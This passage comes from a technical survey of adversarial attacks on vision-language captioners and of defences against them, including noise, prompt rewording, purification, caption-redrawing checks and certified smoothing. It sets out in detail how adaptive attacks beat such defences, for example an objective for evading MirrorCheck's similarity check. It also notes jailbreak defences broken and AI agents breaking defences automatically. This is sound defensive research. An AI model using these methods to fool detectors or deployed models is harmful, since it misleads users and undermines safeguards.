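| Makes the image less suspicious to a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

The generative model provides a real gain of 33.7 points, about half of what its designers reported. The next two defences make an already robust classifier slightly worse. The last defence can't help in principle, because raising the classifier's confidence in its prediction doesn't change the prediction. It only flattens the loss, which weakens attacks that rely on the gradient or the confidence scores. Croce and colleagues showed this with an attack that uses only the predicted class.

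These samples aren't random, and Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrate different ideas, so the results don't give an exact failure rate for new defences. But failures are common enough that even an adaptive evaluation by a defence's developers needs independent confirmation.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Defences that protect CLIP at inference time have also failed under strong attacks. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced the test-time counterattack (TTC), which adds a second perturbation to push the image's vector away from where the attack put it. The paper acknowledges that adaptive attacks have circumvented earlier test-time defences. *TTP* (2025) later reported that TTC averaged only 6.8% accuracy under a strong attack, and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found TTC highly vulnerable to a 100-step PGD attack.

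Both papers come from researchers proposing competing defences, who have a reason to make TTC look weak. But if the attack and the code are correct, an adversarial image that fools TTC is a real failure, whatever the researchers' motives. Their results are less informative when they favour their own methods. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), researchers commonly compute the attack on CLIP without the defence, then test each defence on the resulting images. TTC may therefore have failed against attacks that weren't adapted to it, and if its successors were tested the same way, their scores may be too high. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing defences of this type degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. *ATAC* (2025) does include adaptive attacks and claims "nontrivial robustness" against them, but the defence's designers ran this test themselves.

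*TARO* (2026) tested two diffusion purifiers with DiffBreak, an attack published in 2025, and both had 0.0% accuracy. DiffBreak makes broad, smooth changes and limits how different the image looks rather than how far each pixel value moves, so the result doesn't refute a claim about an ℓ∞ budget. It does show that purifiers don't remove every change that is hard to see.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. It fully or substantially broke 12 defences against harmful or hijacked prompts, and it criticises researchers for still testing new defences on fixed sets of old attack prompts.

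Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one needs tuning to its defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested how far AI agents could get. They gave the agents the code of 51 published defences for image classifiers and counted an attack as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half of the original figure. The best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

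| Stage | Defences, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Succeed with a one-step attack | 13 |
| Succeed with a many-step attack | 11 |

When masking made a gradient-based attack fail, the agent never found the right fix. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the published defences, and 87% of a separate set of 24 rewritten as exercises with simple code. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results probably understate what newer ones can do. An attempt cost less than four dollars per defence, so an evaluator can easily add one. But an agent may fail because a software library is outdated, not because the defence is robust. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow.

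### Signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator can often tell that an attack isn't working without knowing the true robust score. The easiest check is to switch off the defence and run the attack on the original captioner. If the captioner's score doesn't fall close to the floor, the attack is too weak or has a bug, and a high score for the defended captioner is little evidence that the defence works. The attacks on Sim-CLIP and SLADE failed this check.

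Another sign that the search is stuck is a score that levels off well above the floor as the budget grows. If at least one of 100,000 random perturbations fools the model and the gradient attack finds none that do, the gradient is misleading.

A transfer attack that does more damage than a white-box attack at the same budget is also a bad sign. A white-box attacker could use the transferred images too, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong. One 2018 defence replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros and added adversarial training. It kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial images transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues then reduced its accuracy to 30% with BPDA, well below that of adversarial training alone.

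AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, can hide this sign because by default it returns the clean image when it fails to fool the model it is attacking. Most attacks on a robust model fail, so most of the images transferred from it are clean. For one defence, Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack's default output and 52.2% when they also transferred the perturbed images from failed attacks.

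An attacker who knows more about the defence should not do less damage. Someone who knows about a detector or a random step can ignore it, so the best informed attack can't be weaker than the best uninformed one. The adaptive attack on AID-purifier showed no benefit, which could have been a reason to redesign it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* cites cases in which AutoAttack's version for randomized models did less damage to purifiers than its standard version. The same reasoning applies when a one-step attack beats a many-step attack.

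These signs can expose a bad attack, but an attack that shows none of them may still be bad. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case of masking.

### What a failed attack is worth

Such testing can never prove that a defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined had passed adaptive tests until someone built better attacks. A proof of robustness avoids this problem within its stated limits, but most captioner defences don't have one.

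A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defence if the attack was likely to break a weak one. Suppose that 90 of 100 new defences are weak, and that a serious adaptive attack breaks 90% of the weak ones. Nine weak defences and ten strong ones survive, so a surviving defence has a 47% chance of being weak, down from 90%. If a careless attack breaks only 20% of the weak ones, 72 of them survive, and the chance falls only to 88%. If a defence survives a second serious attack, whose failures are independent of those of the first serious attack, the chance drops to 8%. Attacks that share a loss or a stand-in are not independent, so repeating the same attack with minor changes adds much less evidence.

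The numbers are invented, but they help show why adversarial training is trusted more than most defences. Athalye and colleagues attacked it as hard as the others and measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255, which did not refute its designers' claims. It had also passed its designers' own checks for masked gradients.

A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defence when the attackers had a good reason to succeed, knew the whole defence and could use as much computing time as they needed. Athalye and colleagues reject limiting attacks to a few thousand steps, because making an attack ten times slower doesn't make a defence more robust. Publishing the code and weights lets other people attack the defence too. If nobody can run it, the lack of a published successful attack isn't evidence that it works.

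## Defences applied to the image or prompt at inference time

A developer who can't retrain the captioner can still change what goes into it. Some defences add noise to the image, compress it or redraw it. Others reword the prompt or ask the captioner several questions and combine the answers. These defences leave the captioner's weights unchanged, so they are easy to add to an existing system, but they are hard to test because the tester has to design an attack that accounts for the added step.

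### Random noise

The simplest of these defences adds a small random number to every pixel value before the image reaches the encoder. Malik and colleagues tested uniform and Gaussian noise on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. Without noise, the attack ensemble at 8/255 reduces the model's average CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k to 1.1, and the model answers none of the test questions about images correctly. Malik and colleagues report that noise raises performance under attack to "levels comparable with robust models" and has little effect on performance on clean images. The comparison is imprecise because robust models' scores differ a lot under this attack. FARE-4 averages a CIDEr of 13.0 on the two captioning datasets, and AdvXLCLIP-L averages 41.6.

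It isn't obvious why noise should help. Suppose a feature in the encoder adds up 10,000 pixel values, and the attacker raises each by 4 levels out of 255. The feature rises by 40,000. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 16 levels is four times as large as the perturbation at each pixel, but most of it cancels out in the sum, where its standard deviation is only 1,600. The noise therefore hardly changes the perturbation's effect on the feature.

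Image encoders are nonlinear, and an ordinary attack fits the perturbation to the encoder's response at one exact image. Noise changes that response, so many of the attacker's changes no longer help the attack. Measurements by Malik and colleagues support this explanation. When they compared LLaVA's image vectors for clean images with those for attacked images after adding noise, the cosine similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased. The same noise also moved the vectors of attacked images further than those of clean images. For their own adversarially trained captioner, the similarity was already about 0.95, and noise barely changed it.

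One interpretation is that clean photographs lie in a broad region that CLIP learned well, while adversarial images lie in a fragile region outside it. This may be true of images from an ordinary attack, but an attacker who expects the defence to add noise can search for an adversarial image that isn't fragile.

The amount of noise also affects honest users. In the test of damaged photographs described earlier, severe Gaussian noise lowered LLaVA's score without any attack. A developer should use clean images to choose the noise level before looking at the results under attack.

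### What the attacker knows about the noise

Malik and colleagues call noise a "practical black-box defense", which is confusing because their attackers have the captioner's architecture, weights and gradients. In this study, the term refers to what the attacker doesn't know about the defence, and even that varies. One passage describes an attacker who doesn't know what the user does to the image, and another describes one who doesn't know the particular noise that the system will draw. The study effectively has three attackers:

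| Attacker | Has the weights | Knows that noise is added | Knows its range | Knows the exact draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | yes | no | no | no |
| EOT | yes | yes | uses a range that covers the real one | no |
| "Fully white-box" | yes | yes | presumably | unclear |

Malik and colleagues report that noise still helps substantially against an attacker who uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over many draws of the noise. They say this result does not extend to "fully white-box adaptive adversaries".

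How much this exception matters depends on what the third attacker knows. If the attacker knows the exact noise drawn, the exception is minor. The attacker can then include the noise in the calculation as a fixed pattern, but can't know it in advance when a system draws new noise for every image. If the attacker knows only the procedure and attacks it more thoroughly, the exception is serious, because anyone who reads the system's code could do the same. According to the appendix, an adversary who knows the transformations might be able to design an attack that gets around them, which suggests that the third attacker knows only the procedure.

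EOT also makes APGD harder to run well. APGD halves its step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, but with random noise the measured loss goes up and down by chance. If each step raises the true loss by 0.1 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 64% of the steps will seem to raise the loss, so APGD halves its step size even though every step was a good one. Averaging over 16 times as many draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.05, and about 92% of the steps then seem to raise the loss.

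The ensemble has a similar problem. It stops attacking an image as soon as the caption scores below 10, but with a random defence one bad caption may be due to chance. If an image gets a bad caption on half the draws, the ensemble may drop it after the first one, although further attack could have produced bad captions on nearly all draws. An evaluator should score several draws before dropping an image, and use new draws for the final result. Both problems make noise look more effective than it is, so the EOT result is encouraging but needs repeating with more draws and steps.

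### A warning or a random string in the prompt

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, left the image alone and changed the prompt. They attacked LLaVA on 1,000 COCO images at 8/255, using a single APGD attack with 100 steps, and placed different texts before the request for a short caption. The CIDEr scores were:

| Text before the request | 7B, clean | 7B, attacked | 13B, clean | 13B, attacked |
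|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.0 | 12.5 | 123.7 | 7.0 |
| The image could be adversarially perturbed | 112.8 | 91.5 | 125.3 | 113.5 |
| Consider the image as adversarially perturbed | 64.1 | 54.1 | 122.1 | 114.7 |
| A string of random letters and digits | 120.9 | 94.6 | 120.5 | 111.7 |
| A sentence about clouds over an ancient city | 108.0 | 88.5 | 120.7 | 111.1 |

A string of nonsense scores higher than any adversarially trained encoder in this report, so these scores don't measure robustness. It also scores about as well as the warnings, so telling the captioner about the attack can't be helping much. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more to their inputs when those inputs are hard to relate to each other.

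A simpler explanation is that the attack was fitted to the original prompt. The paper describes giving the adversarial images to the model with different types of prompts, which suggests that the researchers made the images once and reused them. If so, the test used a fixed attack set, and the old perturbations would have failed because the prompt changed.

The 13B results fit this explanation. APGD does more damage than plain PGD with the original prompt, leaving 7.0 points compared with 14.6, but less damage with each of the four new prompts. With the random string, for example, APGD leaves 111.7 points and PGD leaves 105.2. A stronger optimizer that fits the original prompt more closely could easily produce images that work less well with other prompts.

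The attacks also appear not to have been very strong. With its original prompt, the 7B model scored 18.5 points under plain PGD at 4/255 but 22.8 at 8/255, although the larger budget should have lowered the score.

Malik and colleagues retested the same four prompt changes under the attack ensemble at 8/255. Captioners with the original encoder improved only slightly. Those with robust encoders improved somewhat more, so rewording the prompt may be a useful addition to a robust encoder. The retest doesn't show whether the first result failed because the attack was too short or used the wrong prompt.

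Rewording the prompt should help LLaVA only a little, because its encoder doesn't receive the prompt and the language model gets the same image vectors whatever the user asks. Rewording can help only if those vectors still contain the information the caption needs and the attack has steered the language model away from it. Mei and colleagues' attack on the encoder, which uses no prompt, reduced undefended LLaVA's captioning score to about its minimum. An evaluator can test any defence that changes only the text with an attack like this, or with an attack on the whole captioner that includes the new prompt.

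### Many questions about one image

Xu and colleagues' defence, PDA (paraphrase, decompose, aggregate), uses a separate language model to produce multiple rewordings of the user's request and split each into simple questions, such as how many animals there are or what colour the bowl is. The captioner answers every question about the same image, and the language model combines the answers. For captions, PDA uses two rewordings with five questions each, so the captioner runs ten times. For the other two tasks, it uses five rewordings with three questions each.

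These are the main results for LLaVA-1.5-7B under PGD at 2/255. ImageNet-D tests object recognition in generated images, and the caption score is the similarity, according to CLIP, between the generated captions and the true descriptions:

| Defence | VQA-v2, clean / attacked | ImageNet-D, clean / attacked | COCO captions, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% / 44.5% | 62.5% / 24.8% | 0.858 / 0.753 |
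| PDA | 87.1% / 75.4% | 75.8% / 57.0% | 0.860 / 0.774 |
| FARE | 82.8% / 70.3% | 64.0% / 51.1% | 0.835 / 0.806 |

PDA does best on question answering and recognition, but on captioning it recovers only a fifth of the score lost to the attack, while FARE recovers about half. PDA still scores higher on clean images, so FARE has the better average caption score only if more than about 44% of images are adversarial. An attacked score of 0.753 is also hard to judge without knowing what unrelated captions would score. Short descriptions of photographs have much in common, so even unrelated ones may score well above 0.

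On ImageNet-D, PDA raises accuracy by 13.3 points on clean images and 32.2 points on attacked ones. Asking more questions seems to help with recognition in general, so part of the gain on attacked images does not come from robustness to the attack.

The attack was probably weak, because the undefended model still answered 25% of the recognition questions and 45% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly. Quadrupling the budget to 8/255 lowered these scores only to 17% and 39%, while PDA scored 54% and 72%. At the same budget, Malik and colleagues' ensemble attack reduced undefended LLaVA's accuracy on VQA-v2 to 0. The two papers used different samples and got different clean scores, but this can't plausibly explain a 39-point gap.

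Xu and colleagues did run adaptive attacks. They used EOT to average over PDA's random rewordings, over its random splits into questions, or over both:

| Attack | ImageNet-D, no defence | ImageNet-D, PDA | VQA-v2, no defence | VQA-v2, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 25% | 57% | 45% | 75% |
| EOT over rewordings | 20% | 53% | 41% | 72% |
| EOT over splits | 23% | 55% | 40% | 70% |
| EOT over both | 21% | 54% | 42% | 74% |

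On VQA-v2, the attack on both parts does the least harm of the three, leaving PDA only one point below its score under ordinary PGD. It should do the most harm, because it matches the deployed system. A likely reason is that averaging over two kinds of randomness needs more samples, and without them the gradient is noisier.

A second problem is that all three EOT attacks damage the undefended model more than ordinary PGD does, even though PGD attacks that model directly and the others were built for PDA. The differences are only two to five points, but they are consistent across all six comparisons. PGD therefore missed perturbations that the EOT attacks found. The results don't show that PDA fails, but they give little reason to think that 70% is near its true robust accuracy. The adaptive tests also covered only question answering and recognition, not captioning.

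Xu and colleagues' tests of other text defences are also relevant to the random string. SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt with random characters changed or inserted, then combines the answers. On attacked COCO images, it scored between 0.741 and 0.746, slightly below the undefended model's 0.753, so randomly altering the prompt evidently does not reliably protect captions.

Using more rewordings didn't help much. For one version of PDA on LLaVA, accuracy on attacked ImageNet-D images was 49.2% with three rewordings, 53.2% with five and 52.2% with nine. If each answer were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 65% of the time with three answers and 73% with nine. Voting helps much less when the answers share errors, and here every answer depends on the same damaged image vectors.

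A better attack may be possible because the helper that rewrites the prompt doesn't receive the image when it writes the questions. The helper is a commercial model by default, so the attacker can't compute its gradient, but they can collect a large set of likely questions in advance and optimize the image against all of them. They could instead attack the encoder and ignore the questions. The language model that merges the answers doesn't receive the image either, so it can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

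PDA also increased the processing time per image on ImageNet-D with LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 4.5 seconds without a defence to 15.5 seconds. Versions without the splitting step took between 5.5 and 10.5 seconds.

### Compression

JPEG compression takes much less computation. It divides the image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Weak, fine patterns often round to zero, which removes part of the perturbation along with some image detail.

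Xu and colleagues found that compression alone raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 51% on ImageNet-D and from 45% to 68% on VQA-v2. That is about 80% of PDA's gain, without any extra questions. Random changes to the image did slightly better, with 55% and 70%, and combining them with PDA gave 67% and 80%.

The combined result might mean that the two defences fix different errors, or that the attacked images are so fragile that any further change makes them less harmful. Xu and colleagues describe the threat as white-box, but this doesn't show whether the attack included the compression step. An attacker who includes it needs BPDA to approximate gradients through the rounding. Without such a test, the 51% and 68% are evidence of protection only against attackers who don't expect compression.

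Compression still has some practical value, since websites often recompress images anyway. An attacker who publishes an image on such a site has to make the attack survive recompression, and a defence that relies on compression should assume that the attacker will do so.

### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion models can remove more than compression can, because they learn what photographs normally look like. A purifier such as DiffPure first mixes the image with random noise. If x is the image with its values scaled to run from −1 to 1, and n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mixture is

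z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

where a smaller a means more noise. Each run of the denoising network then estimates the noise in the current image and removes a little of it, until an ordinary photograph remains.

Suppose a is 0.8. A perturbation of 4/255, about 0.031 on this scale, shrinks to 0.028, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.447, 16 times as large. As the example of the 10,000 pixels showed, the noise alone wouldn't stop the perturbation from adding up inside an encoder. The denoising network provides the rest of the protection by rebuilding the hidden details from what it learned in training on ordinary photographs, in which the attacker's pattern is very unlikely to occur.

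The purifier has to guess details of the user's image in the same way. A smaller value of a removes more of the perturbation, but it may also turn a horse into a cow or replace the lettering on a sign with plausible but meaningless text. This matters more for captioning than for classification, because a caption may mention a small object or a word in the picture. A caption can describe the altered picture fluently and still mislead the user about the original. An evaluator should therefore measure the clean score with the purifier switched on.

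Purification takes a lot of compute for both the defender and the attacker. With 100 denoising steps, the defender runs the denoising network 100 times before captioning each image. An attacker who runs 100 steps of APGD and averages the exact gradient over 20 draws at each step must backpropagate through that network 200,000 times per image. An evaluator without enough compute for this may attack a purifier with fewer denoising steps or use fewer draws, and the robust score then partly depends on how much compute the evaluator had.

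In the classifier tests described earlier, purification held up fairly well under one strong attack and failed completely under another, but neither test measured a robust score for captions. A captioner could do better or worse, since a small error in the cleaned image can change one word and leave the rest of the caption correct. Malik and colleagues cite work that applied diffusion models to images given to vision-language models, but those images were designed to provoke harmful answers rather than wrong captions.

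### Redrawing the picture from its caption

MirrorCheck tests for false captions by giving each caption to a text-to-image model and comparing the generated picture with the original. If the caption for a photograph of horses describes a giraffe, the generated picture shows a giraffe and looks different from the photograph. MirrorCheck encodes both pictures with an image encoder and flags the original if the cosine similarity between their vectors is below a threshold.

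This should work well against crude attacks. A caption such as "Please reset your password" produces a picture of a screen or a form, which looks nothing like a beach. It should work less well when only one detail is wrong, which is the kind of mistake defended captioners tend to make under attack. Pictures of a cat on a sofa and a dog on a sofa look similar, as do pictures of a train and a tram.

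True captions can also cause false alarms because they leave out most of the picture. "A dog on a sofa" doesn't give the breed, the wallpaper or the camera angle, so the generator fills in its own. If the similarity averages 0.75 for true captions and 0.55 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for both, a threshold of 0.65 catches 89% of the false captions but also rejects 11% of the true ones.

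The generator may seem to block gradient attacks, since the caption consists of separate words and has no gradient. But in a targeted attack, the attacker already knows what the caption will be. They can generate a picture r from the target text ŷ in advance and then search for a perturbation that satisfies both parts of the system:

minimize L(x + δ, ŷ) − λ · cos(e(x + δ), e(r)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

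The encoder used for the comparison is e. The first term makes the captioner write the target caption, and the second makes the photograph's vector resemble that of the generated picture. The attacker does not need to backpropagate through the generator. If the system compares vectors from the captioner's own encoder, the two terms may reinforce each other, because the attack on the captioner already moves the image's vectors towards the target. The generator draws a slightly different picture each time, so the attacker should average the second term over several pictures.

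MirrorCheck would be harder to evade if it used a different, robust encoder for the comparison. The attacker would have to fool two unlike networks with the same small perturbation, and images made for one encoder often fail on another. A convincing test therefore needs to attack the captioner and the comparison encoder together, not just the captioner. It should also include false captions that differ from the true caption by a single object.

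### Counterattacks and feature steering

Several defences for CLIP start from the damaged image and try to undo the attack. TTC, mentioned earlier, adds a second perturbation η that moves the image's vector as far as possible from where it is now. With x′ for the attacked image and φ for the encoder, the idea is

maximize ‖φ(x′ + η) − φ(x′)‖ over η, within a small limit on η

If an attack has moved an image's vector to the wrong position, moving it away from there may bring it closer to the correct one. But the correct direction is unknown, and a clean image's vector is already correct and shouldn't be moved. TTP instead adjusts padding around the image.

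Jang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *T-VSS*, change the vector directly. Their method works in five steps:

1. Make 63 randomly altered copies of the image and compute CLIP's vector for each, as well as for the original.
2. Subtract the original's vector from each of the others, and find the few directions that account for 90% of the differences.
3. Give more weight to copies whose vectors closely match those of other copies.
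4. Find one shift, within those directions, that makes CLIP more certain of its classification across the weighted copies.
5. Apply the shift to all the vectors and average the resulting predictions.

The method relies on two observations about attacked images. The attack tends to move the vectors of different copies in partly the same direction, so one shift can help many of them. The differences between copies also lie in few directions. For CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, an average of 1.5 directions covered 90% of the differences for attacked images, compared with 8.6 for clean ones. The method therefore has only one or two numbers to adjust for a typical attacked image, and it needs just one update.

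The fourth step measures certainty by entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Entropy is the same whichever class is ahead, so increasing certainty helps if the right class is still ahead for most copies, but reinforces the mistake if the attacker has put the wrong class ahead for most of them.

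On eight classification datasets, the method raised the average accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 from 0.4% to 48.5% under an attack of only seven PGD steps at 1/255. For two larger encoders, attacked with 100 steps at 4/255, the method reached 45.8% and 53.8%, 2.9 and 2.2 points above the best earlier defence. Jang and colleagues state that the attacker has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the defence, so all these results come from images made against CLIP without the defence. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over the same kinds of altered copies the defence uses, so that CLIP assigns most of them to the same wrong class before the defence begins.

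Even a perfect result in this test would be little evidence about how T-VSS affects captions. Calculating the certainty in step four requires a list of class names, which a captioner doesn't have. The certainty of the next word would be a poor replacement, because "dog" and "puppy" may both be correct and a good captioner should be uncertain between them. T-VSS also corrects the single vector that CLIP compares with text. LLaVA instead uses the patch vectors from an earlier layer, so the correction would not reach its language model.

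TTC and TTP would be easier to try, because they produce a changed image that any captioner can take as input. But their published accuracies measure how often CLIP picks the right class name, and an image's vector can move close enough to "dog" for CLIP to pick that name without recovering the sofa, the dog's colour or what it is doing. Testing them as defences for a captioner would require scoring its captions under an attack that passes through both the counterattack and the language model.

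## Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Every robust score in the earlier sections is only an upper limit on robustness. A proof gives a lower limit by guaranteeing that no change to the image within a stated size can alter the certified answer, whatever attack someone invents later.

In 2019, methods for proving robustness by tracing a perturbation through a network's calculations didn't scale to networks large enough for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter avoided this problem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) with a proof that uses only the network's answers to noisy copies of the image.

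### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier f into a new one, g. It makes many copies of the image x, adds fresh Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that f chooses most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + n) = c )

An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues prove that a class with probability p on the clean image keeps a probability of at least

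Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ is the normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The class keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the certified radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

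With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. A change of size 0.5 can lower the winner's probability to 91% at worst, and a change of size 1 to 63%. The proof holds for any f, including one that gives random answers, so it also covers a captioner that samples its words.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the likely winner.
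2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, use it in place of p to compute R. Otherwise, give no certificate.

If 9,930 of 10,000 copies get the winning class, for instance, the bound is about 0.99. Even when every copy gets the same class, the radius grows slowly with the number of copies:

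| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A user who receives an image doesn't know whether somebody has altered it, but the system can compute the radius around the received version. If the attacker's change was smaller than that radius, the system would give the original image the same answer. The proof covers only the answer's stability, so the answer may still be wrong.

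### When two captions count as the same answer

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the model's outputs on noisy copies of an image, so the same output has to recur. A captioning model might describe copies of one photograph as "a dog on a sofa", "a brown dog lying on a couch" or any of hundreds of other correct sentences. If each sentence counts as its own class, none gets a majority and smoothing can't certify a caption.

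*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second model, called an oracle, to sort the outputs into classes. In the simplest version, the oracle labels each output harmful or harmless and the system counts the labels. In the most general version, the oracle compares each new output with the earlier ones. If an earlier output has the same meaning, it gets another vote; otherwise, the new output starts its own class. The system returns the answer with the most votes.

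The general version has a difficulty that the harmful-or-harmless version avoids. "A dog on a sofa" and "a cat on a sofa" may each count as equivalent to "a pet on a sofa" without being equivalent to each other. The grouping then depends on which caption came first, but the proof requires classes that stay fixed while the system counts. It would be safer to choose one caption from a small first batch and then check only whether each new caption means the same as that one.

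The oracle also makes mistakes. Seferis and colleagues assume that only two types of answer occur and that the oracle confuses them at the same rate ε, below one half, in both directions. If q is the lower bound on the winner's share according to the oracle, the corrected bound is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When q = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, p is 0.97. Under these assumptions, the correction never lowers a bound that is above one half, so the system can use q without correcting it, even when ε is unknown.

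If the oracle's error rates are unequal, the certified radius can be much too large. Suppose 60% of the outputs are harmless and the oracle recognizes all of them, but also passes 30% of the harmful ones. It then labels 72% of outputs harmless, which with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.29 instead of 0.13. An attacker could aim for captions that the oracle tends to misjudge. The certificate would still hold for the oracle's verdict, because the captioner and the oracle together are just another classifier, but it would not guarantee that the verdict matches the caption's real meaning.

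### Only harmful and harmless responses

Seferis and colleagues tested only the harmful-or-harmless version. They gave LLaVA 1.6 harmful requests, each with an image, and used the language model Gemma 2 as the oracle. They did not certify any open captions or test the grouping by meaning, so it is unknown how often a captioner would reach a majority under noise.

Their main result concerns the number of copies. With σ = 0.5, 100 copies gave about half the average radius that 10,000 copies gave, and about 60% of the radius from 1,000. Their formula predicts this. Compared with an unlimited number of copies, n copies keep a share of the radius of about

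1 − 1.64 · z / √n

where z is 3.29 for the 0.1% error rate. That gives 46% for 100 copies and 95% for 10,000. A certificate from fewer copies is just as valid but covers smaller changes. For one request in their examples, the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise, and the method correctly refused to certify it as harmless.

Other methods use a distance between outputs instead of a vote. *Center Smoothing* (2021) picks an output close to most of the others and limits how far an attack can move it, but its comparison with an earlier bound uses networks that reconstruct images. Applying the method to captions would first require finding a distance that treats "puppy" and "dog" as close and "dog" and "cat" as far apart.

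Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the vision encoder instead. They average the encoder's output vector over noisy copies of the image and guarantee a minimum cosine similarity with the clean image's vector. At σ = 0.5, CLIP's similarity provably stayed above 0.5 within an average radius of 0.101. Adding a network that removes noise and another that adjusts the vectors raised that radius to 0.455. The guarantee extends to choosing the best match from a fixed list of texts, but not to a caption that a language model writes word by word. The description could still change at a cosine similarity of 0.5. The guarantee also covers only CLIP's summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA reads the patch vectors.

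Xia and colleagues' attacks on the protected CLIP encoder show the difference between a proof and a test. At an ℓ2 size of 8, 79.8% of images stayed above the similarity limit under plain PGD, but only 5.4% did under APGD. The certificate gives no guarantee at that size, since even at 0.75 it covered only 0.8% of images.

### Half a level per pixel

Most of the attacks on captioners limit the change to each pixel value, while the certified radius limits the total ℓ2 size. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values. If an attacker changes every one by 4/255, the ℓ2 size is

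(4/255) · √338,688 = 9.1

The radius of 1.16 from the earlier example is about an eighth of that. Spread evenly over the image, it allows a change of 0.51/255 per value, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The certificate still covers changes to fewer values, such as one step on 26% of them or four steps on 1.6%. It doesn't cover the 1/255 perturbations that ruined OpenFlamingo's captions, because those change most of the values.

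Using more noisy copies can't extend the guarantee to 4/255. Even with 100,000 copies in perfect agreement, the radius of 1.91 corresponds to only 0.84/255. Covering 4/255 at p = 0.99 would require σ = 3.9, which is nearly four times the range from black to white and would completely obscure the image the model has to describe.

Increasing the image size doesn't help much either. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, since averaging neighbouring pixels removes some of it. Doubling an image's height and width roughly doubles the noise it can tolerate, but also doubles the ℓ2 size of a change of 4/255 to every value, so the guarantee per pixel stays about the same.

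A smoothed captioner might still resist many attacks outside its certified radius, because the theorem allows for the worst classifier that could have produced the observed votes, and a real network may be more robust than that. Testing this would require an adaptive attack.

### The cost in accuracy and model calls

Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 levels out of 255. An ordinary network has never been trained on images like that, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Even so, accuracy on ImageNet fell as the noise grew:

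| Radius | Noise σ | Accuracy without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Noise would probably degrade captions more than class labels, since captions depend more on small details. It would also make the captions differ more from copy to copy, which lowers p and shrinks the radius. Cleaning each copy with a denoising network helps, but the network may invent details, as diffusion purification can. None of these studies reports CIDEr for a smoothed captioner, so it is unknown how much caption quality would drop.

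Certifying one image with 10,000 copies requires generating 10,000 captions and running the oracle's comparisons. Seferis and colleagues needed 38 seconds for 1,000 copies on four A100 graphics processors. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take more than six minutes per image, and a test set of 500 images would take about 53 hours. With 100 copies, they needed 2.8 seconds.

A system that only answers can use fewer noisy copies of the image than one that also computes a certified radius. Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, but it abstained on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the system abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie, even with a change that is within the certified radius.

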